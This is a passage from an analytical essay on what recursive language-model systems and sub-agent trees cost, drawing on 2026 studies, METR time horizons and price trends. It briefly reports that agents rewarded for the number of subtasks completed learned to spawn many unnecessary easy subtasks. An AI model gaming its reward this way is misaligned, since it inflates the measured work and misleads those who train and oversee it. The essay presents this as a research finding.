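| 0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| 1 | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
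| 2 | 66.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.55 | 56.5, $1.10 | 65.5, $0.33 |
| 3 | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

Raising the depth limit from 1 to 3 increased the cost by 18 to 36 percent on three of the tasks and halved it on the fourth. If the model had built full trees with ten-way splits, the number of nodes would have grown about 100-fold. A higher limit allows deeper recursion but doesn't require it, and GPT-5 apparently didn't go deeper often. It's hard to be sure, because Zhang and colleagues broke down the number of calls only for runs with a limit of 1.

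For the same reason, the table shows what it costs to run a capable model that is allowed to build a tree of depth three, not what a tree of that depth costs.

### Ten calls or three thousand

The number of calls depended heavily on the model. On a simple task, GPT-5 made around ten, while the open model Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. In one run, Qwen3-Coder had to find which of two kinds of question was more common in a list of 3,182, and it wrote a function that made a separate call for each question. In another run, it classified questions in batches of 100, which would have reduced the 3,182 calls to 32. The researchers had already warned it in its instructions against making too many calls, because without a warning it tried to use a call for everything.

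Code can also do work that would otherwise need a large tree of model calls. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of users, but the model doesn't have to look at each pair. In one run on this task, Qwen3-Coder classified 787 questions in eight batched calls. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users who met the condition and listed all 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs.

At that point the model had its answer ready, but it kept checking by classifying the questions again several times. It then returned a different answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

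A successful search can be cheap. For one question about a festival, GPT-5 searched 8.3 million tokens of documents by keyword, found a promising article, and made three calls to read it and confirm the answer. This cost 8 cents, while having GPT-5-mini read 6 to 11 million tokens would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75.

Costs therefore vary widely around the average. With a depth limit of 1, the median run was cheaper than the median single call, but the average was higher because of a few long runs in which the model struggled to find an answer. With a limit of 2, questions about lines cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Fifty questions would produce both figures if 49 cost 64 cents each and one cost about $24, though the real distribution is probably less extreme. Such a system needs a spending limit as well as a depth limit.

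### What would equal accuracy cost without recursion?

Single calls were cheaper than the recursive system in most cases but scored much lower on every task, so the experiment provides no cost comparison at equal accuracy.

In the one comparison with another method at the same score, an agent that summarized the text whenever its context window filled up answered 58 percent of the code questions correctly, at $1.31 per question. The recursive system got the same score for 18 cents per question with a limit of 0 and 15 cents with a limit of 3. A limit of 0 allows no calls to other models, so most of the saving came from searching the text with code.

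For another test, LongCoT-mini, Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy but no calls, tokens or dollars, so we can't tell whether the recursive system's improvement was worth its cost. The test consists of long problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent of the problems by itself, 50.6 percent as a recursive system with a limit of 1, and 65.6 percent when it also got hints on how to split them. The hints included storing every verified answer for reuse, which is a form of caching. They helped most in computer science, where the recursive system solved only 11 percent without them and 46 percent with them.

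### When an extra level makes things worse

Qwen3-Coder did worse on some tasks when its recursion depth limit rose from 1 to 2. Its score on questions about lines fell from 48 to 26, and the average cost rose from $0.61 to $1.03. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and at the higher limit the models it called could make the same errors. But its score on the document questions rose from 44.7 to 68.

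*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other open models. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text, which both models could do perfectly in a single call. The table shows the results for one of the models, DeepSeek v3.2.

| | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 100% | 3.6 seconds |
| Depth limit 1 | 85% | 89.3 seconds |
| Depth limit 2 | 70% | 344.5 seconds |

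The first level multiplied the time by 25 and the second by almost four. But token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100 between the two limits, so the extra time didn't come from more text. In the logs, models checked the same answers repeatedly, one call after another, and some runs probably failed early. In one case, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" in the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of using the text.

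Each result is based on only 20 questions and one run, so small differences mean little. On questions about lines, DeepSeek's score rose from 0 with a single call to 42.1 with a limit of 1, but the 0 is misleading because the single call found the answers and gave them in the wrong format. The other model, Kimi K2, fell from 86.6 to 60. Recursion may only add chances for error when a model can already handle the text.

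Other work also suggests that the gains do not always come from the recursive calls. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), a model that revised its own search programs without calling other models could beat the recursive version in less time on texts of at least 131,000 tokens.

One can also take the decision away from the model again. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, used a planner that chooses the number of parts k and the largest leaf size τ before the run. A text of length n then needs a depth of

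d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 128,000 tokens, two-way splits and leaves of 8,000 tokens, the depth is four and there are 16 leaves. The model works only on the leaves, and tested code does everything else. This was more accurate than the model-controlled version in 29 of 36 comparisons and 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast. So a good part of the time in the original system went into decisions about splitting, at least on tasks regular enough for a standard plan.

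### Training a model to delegate

The models in these experiments had mostly not learned when a call is worthwhile. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to decide this. An agent can start copies of itself on subtasks, one after another or all at once, and the copies can do the same. Each agent stops when it declares its task finished or runs out of steps. The limit during training was 15 or 25 steps, depending on the benchmark.

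The clearest results come from a crafting game in which an item's ingredients may themselves have to be made from other ingredients. Gandhi and colleagues trained the recursive agent on recipes with four to six levels and tested it on shallower and deeper ones. They compared it with a single agent that had the same kind of training and enough context for every task. In the table, a step is one run of the model, and steps and tokens are averages over the tasks that both agents solved.

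| Recipe levels | Solved, single | Solved, recursive | Steps, single | Steps, recursive | Tokens, single | Tokens, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97% | 100% | 11 | 21 | 25,000 | 34,000 |
| 4–6 | 87% | 98% | 60 | 109 | 775,000 | 181,000 |
| 7–9 | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 8.6 million | 1.2 million |

If we take the middle of each range, the recursive agent's steps grew exponentially, about 1.9-fold per recipe level. The single agent's steps grew almost as fast, about 1.8-fold. Most of the growth therefore came from the recipes themselves, though splitting them up roughly doubled or tripled the number of steps.

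Token use, by contrast, grew about 2.9-fold per level for the single agent and only 1.9-fold for the recursive agent. A single agent rereads its whole history at every step, so its token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The recursive agent spreads the work over many short histories.

The recursive agent's savings are smaller in money than in tokens, because almost everything the single agent reads is repeated text, which providers often sell at a discount. On the hardest recipes, the recursive agent uses a seventh as many tokens as the single agent. If repeated input costs a tenth as much as new input, and output costs five times as much as new input, the recursive agent costs about two-thirds as much. It also writes more, 72,000 tokens compared with 26,000. This fits a theoretical result in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026). With a fixed number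 of levels, recursion keeps each context small, but the total number of tokens the model generates still matches the length of the computation.

The table probably understates the work on hard recipes, since it includes only those the single agent could solve. The recursive agent averaged about 1,100 steps over all tasks, compared with 115 on the tasks both agents could solve.

Again, no single agent matched the recursive agent's accuracy. With 25 attempts per task, only one of which had to succeed, the single agent solved at most 87 percent of all recipes, while the recursive agent solved 96 percent in one attempt. On the hardest recipes, the single agent's 25 attempts took about twice as many steps as the recursive agent's one attempt, but the single agent succeeded 48 percent of the time and the recursive agent 88 percent.

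The recursive agent's token use looked much worse on two other benchmarks. One consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The recursive agent used about 325,000 tokens per question, over 20 times as many as the single agent. The single agent couldn't read the whole transcript during training and had learned to rely on keyword searches. The recursive agent scored 0.32 on average, and the single agent scored 0.20.

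But on this benchmark, token use grew only in proportion to transcript length, as in a summarization tree. The agent used about 147,000, 308,000 and 464,000 tokens on transcripts of 55,000, 118,000 and 175,000 tokens, or 2.6 to 2.7 tokens per token of transcript at every length. Growth was proportional because the agent nearly always cut the transcript into chunks once and went no deeper.

The other benchmark, DeepDive, has web research questions in which each search depends on the result of the one before. On questions that both agents could answer, the recursive agent used 561,000 tokens, 28 times the single agent's 20,000. It also took 18 times as long. Only 1.6 percent of its subtasks ran at the same time as others, compared with 84 percent in the crafting game. But it answered 40 percent of the questions, while the single agent answered 24 percent.

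Training can also sharply increase the number of calls. In one variant, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded agents for the number of subtasks their copies completed. The agents learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate collapsed after 40 rounds of training. Rewarding the share of subtasks completed, rather than the number, avoided this.

### A hundred sub-agents on one programming task

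Commercial coding agents split work in a similar way and can create large trees of sub-agents. Li and colleagues counted how many sub-agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code created when they were free to decide. The average was 6.7 on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium ones and 15.8 on hard ones.

Most of the increase came from LoopsBench, a set of long software projects with many dependent parts, where the average rose from 16 sub-agents on easy tasks to 68 on hard ones. Claude Code created the most, about 134 per hard task, with a peak of around 25 at once. It wrote a script that divided the project into stages, stated which stages depended on others, and added new agents for review near the end. Kimi Code tended to start one large batch. It created only 67 sub-agents per hard task but had a higher peak of 37 at once. Across all difficulty levels, a LoopsBench project took Claude Code an hour and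 a half on average.

Sub-agents usually increased the number of tokens used per solved task. Across all benchmarks, Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.7 million without. Claude Code on LoopsBench was an exception, using about 101 million tokens per solved project with sub-agents and 217 million without. But it solved only 6 of 28 projects with sub-agents and 2 without, so the difference could easily be chance.

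The most common coordination problem was dividing work among so many sub-agents that the budget ran out. It accounted for 154 of the 804 problems that Li and colleagues identified.

### Longer leaves, shallower trees

More capable models can do larger pieces of work without splitting them. Suppose a task would take a person H hours and a model can handle pieces worth h hours. The tree then has about H/h leaves, and a binary tree needs about log₂(H/h) levels, so doubling h removes one level. With ten-way splits it removes only 0.3 of a level, though the number of leaves still halves. (This estimate is our own, and METR, whose measurements it uses, isn't responsible for it.)

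For h we can use the 50 percent time horizon from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is how long human experts take on tasks that a model should complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models of late 2026 probably have longer horizons than that, so 16 hours is a cautious value for them.

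The table gives the number of leaves, with the levels of a binary tree in brackets. The first column uses Ought's 15-minute limit.

| Total work | 15 minutes per leaf | 2 h 17 min | 12 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 160 (8) | 18 (5) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 8,000 (13) | 876 (10) | 167 (8) | 125 (7) |
| 2 million hours (1,000 years) | 8 million (23) | 876,000 (20) | 167,000 (18) | 125,000 (17) |

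From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. If that continues, a binary tree for the same task will get almost two levels shallower every year.

Using fewer, longer leaves doesn't reduce the cost in proportion, because a 16-hour leaf is a long agent run with many steps, not a single call. Longer leaves mainly save the work of splitting, explaining and combining. They also lose some of the readability that made factored cognition attractive, because checking 16 hours of work is much harder than checking 15 minutes.

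A success rate of 50 percent is also far too low for a tree in which every leaf has to be right. METR publishes 80 percent horizons too, but none for 99 percent, which would require many more short tasks. A logistic curve like METR's allows a rough extrapolation, because multiplying the odds of success by a given number always divides the task length by the same factor. If the 80 percent horizon is assumed to be a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, raising the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 makes the task five times shorter, and raising them from 1:1 to 99:1 makes it about 207 times shorter. The 16-hour horizon then shrinks to less than five minutes, so a year of work splits into about 26,000 leaves instead of 125, and the tree is back to 15 levels.

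Voting could recover some of this if failures were random, but many aren't. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The result varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

The estimate also assumes that the task can be split into pieces of the right size. METR excludes tasks that are easy to split, so it wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complicated system, where every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Such a task may need many more than H/h pieces, or may be impossible to split. The horizon does suit leaves well in one respect, because METR's human experts come to each task with little context, like the workers in a tree.

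### What falling prices buy

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. With a fixed budget, a 13-fold price cut pays for 13 times as many nodes. Since each level multiplies a large tree by b, this buys log_b 13 more levels, or 3.7 with a branching factor of 2 and 1.1 with a branching factor of 10. (Epoch AI gives only the price trend. The conversion into levels is our own.)

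Estimates of the trend vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists several earlier estimates, including an Epoch AI range of 10 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the performance level.

| What became cheaper | Price fall per year | Levels gained, b = 2 | Levels gained, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on AIME 2024, a math competition | 3.23-fold | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| A given benchmark score (Epoch AI, 2026) | 13-fold | 3.7 | 1.1 |
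| Correct answers on MATH 500, easier math problems | 24.5-fold | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Tokens at a given performance, upper end of the range | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 3.0 |

A full binary tree of depth 30 has 2.1 billion nodes. At a tenth of a cent per call, roughly the price in the million-step Hanoi experiment, running the tree would cost $2.1 million. With prices falling 13-fold a year, it would cost about $165,000 after one year and $13,000 after two. The cost of the HCH tree with 2¹⁰⁰ people would take about 19 years to fall to a million dollars, if the trend lasted that long.

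Adding these levels to the ones that longer leaves save would be double counting. The price trend applies to a fixed level of ability, while the longest horizons belong to the newest models, which are usually expensive. Someone can either run last year's leaves for much less money or run this year's longer leaves at this year's price.

Cheaper calls don't shorten a chain of steps that must run one after another. A system that delegates freely can also use up the savings. On DeepDive, the recursive agent used 28 times as many tokens as the single agent for the same questions, which cancels out almost 16 months of price cuts at Epoch AI's rate.
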